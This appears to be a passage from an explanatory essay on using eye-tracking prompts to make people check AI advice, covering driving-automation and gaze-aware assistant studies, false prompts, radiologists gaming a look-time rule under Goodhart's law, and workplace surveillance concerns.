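The forced version had the best average because the car steered itself 76% of the time. Its largest errors, which matter more for safety, were almost twice as large as those of the backup version.

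The forced version was meant to keep drivers' eyes on the road, but they seemed to look away slightly more than in manual driving. The researchers had told them to look at the CD player and scored them on the task, so they had little choice. The experiment also had no version in which the car always steered itself, so it can't show whether the threat of losing the automation made drivers more attentive than ordinary automation would.

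A hospital could copy either approach by withdrawing the AI's advice from a radiologist who doesn't check it, or by sending unchecked cases to a second reader. The second option may be less safe than it looks, because radiologists might check less if they knew a colleague would do it for them. Drivers also looked away more when they had a backup.

### AI assistants that follow a reader's eyes

*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used gaze to decide what an AI assistant should explain. Thirty-six people wore smart glasses while they read short texts. Every half second, GPT-4.1 identified what they were looking at. It then listed passages they might have struggled with. After the reading, a voice assistant discussed those passages with them. In the comparison condition, the assistant predicted the difficult passages from the text alone.

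People answered 96.3% of recall questions correctly with the gaze-aware assistant (104 of 108) and 88.9% with the other one (96 of 108). Scores on definitions and on deeper understanding didn't differ significantly.

Five participants said the assistant had misread their behavior. One complained that it treated rereading as a sign of struggle, when they had reread the parts they understood best. Another had been comparing two terms, but the assistant offered a definition of each. This mistake is serious for a system that prompts checking, because people usually verify information by looking back and forth. In early trials, the assistant also interrupted people while they were reading, which frustrated them even when it had correctly identified a problem. A prompt shown when someone accepts an output would at least come at a natural pause.

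None of these experiments tested whether a gaze-based prompt stops people from accepting wrong AI advice. Studies of methods that don't use gaze give some idea of what to expect. *VArify* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which delay an AI's answer, ask for the user's own judgment first or prompt the user to consider alternatives. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests adding an extra click at critical points. But when *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to AI advice, including reflective questions, users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In an experiment cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. A gaze-based prompt would have to work better than these methods to justify the cost of an eye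 tracker.

### False prompts and extra work

Suppose the radiologist handles 200 recommendations a day and the rule prompts her on 30% of them. At five seconds each, the 60 prompts take only five minutes. But if the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, only about one of those prompts will concern wrong advice. Errors are rare, which is also why most warnings from a good detector of unchecked errors can be false. She may soon get into the habit of pressing "accept" a second time without checking.

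Prompting only on difficult cases would help. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 7% of the hardest tenth of cases. If the system prompted her only on those cases, she would get about six prompts a day, and one in 14 would concern wrong advice. However, the system would need a way to recognize hard cases, and it would miss any mistakes in cases that looked easy.

The tracker also causes false prompts. In Cabrall and colleagues' study, the software counted lost data as looking away. This usually worked because drivers who turned towards the CD player were looking away, but the steering also switched a few times when drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

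When prompts are less frequent, users also read more into their absence. A radiologist who sees no prompt may conclude that she has checked enough, although the software tracks only where she looked. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* warns of a similar risk, that people might come to rely too much on labels that respond to their gaze.

### Looking only to silence the prompt

People can satisfy a rule about looking without checking anything. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people received "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly in a search for rare targets. They took longer to report that there was no target but were no more accurate. They may have made up their minds, stopped searching and waited until they could answer without getting a ticket. Similarly, a radiologist could rest her eyes on the upper lobe for a second without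 examining it.

Once people do this, the score stops measuring checking. Suppose radiologists check 60% of recommendations, both before and after a hospital introduces the one-second rule, but learn to look at the X-ray for long enough even when they aren't checking:

| | Before the rule | After people learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked recommendations with at least one second of looking | 95% | 95% |
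| Unchecked recommendations with at least one second of looking | 20% | 90% |
| All recommendations that pass | 65% | 93% |
| Passing recommendations that were really checked | 88% | 61% |

The hospital's figures improve from 65% to 93%, although nobody checks more than before. A pass is now hardly any evidence that a recommendation was checked, because 60% of all recommendations are checked anyway. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. It can happen without deliberate cheating, since a busy radiologist may just learn how long they have to look before the outline disappears.

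A prompt that asks for a value found only in the raw data is harder to satisfy without checking. For example, a physician might have to enter the patient's creatinine level before accepting a drug dose, which requires her to read the laboratory panel and not just look at it. This takes more effort than a glance, so it suits high-stakes decisions better than routine ones. A hospital can test the prompts by planting errors. If people look longer but catch no more of the errors, the prompts have changed where they look without making them check.

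### Surveillance at work

A system that prompts people in real time has to track their eyes throughout the working day. An employer could also use the recordings to rank radiologists by speed, look for signs of fatigue or decide whom to discipline. If a radiologist missed a cancer, a lawyer could use them to show that the radiologist had looked straight at it for two seconds. A jury might see that as negligence, even though radiologists often look that long at tumors they miss.

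Danry and colleagues warn that gaze can reveal sensitive information unrelated to the task. They recommend telling people what the system records and infers, keeping as little raw data as possible, and letting people control when tracking is on. But a radiologist who turns off the tracker also loses the prompts, and a hospital that deletes the recordings can't use them to find out why a prompt failed.

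As a compromise, the radiologist's own workstation could process gaze data and delete it after each decision, much as some webcam studies do on participants' computers. The hospital would receive only group statistics, such as the number of prompts and the share of planted errors that radiologists caught. It could judge whether the system was working without seeing any individual's gaze, and radiologists would have less reason to change where they look just to satisfy the tracker.
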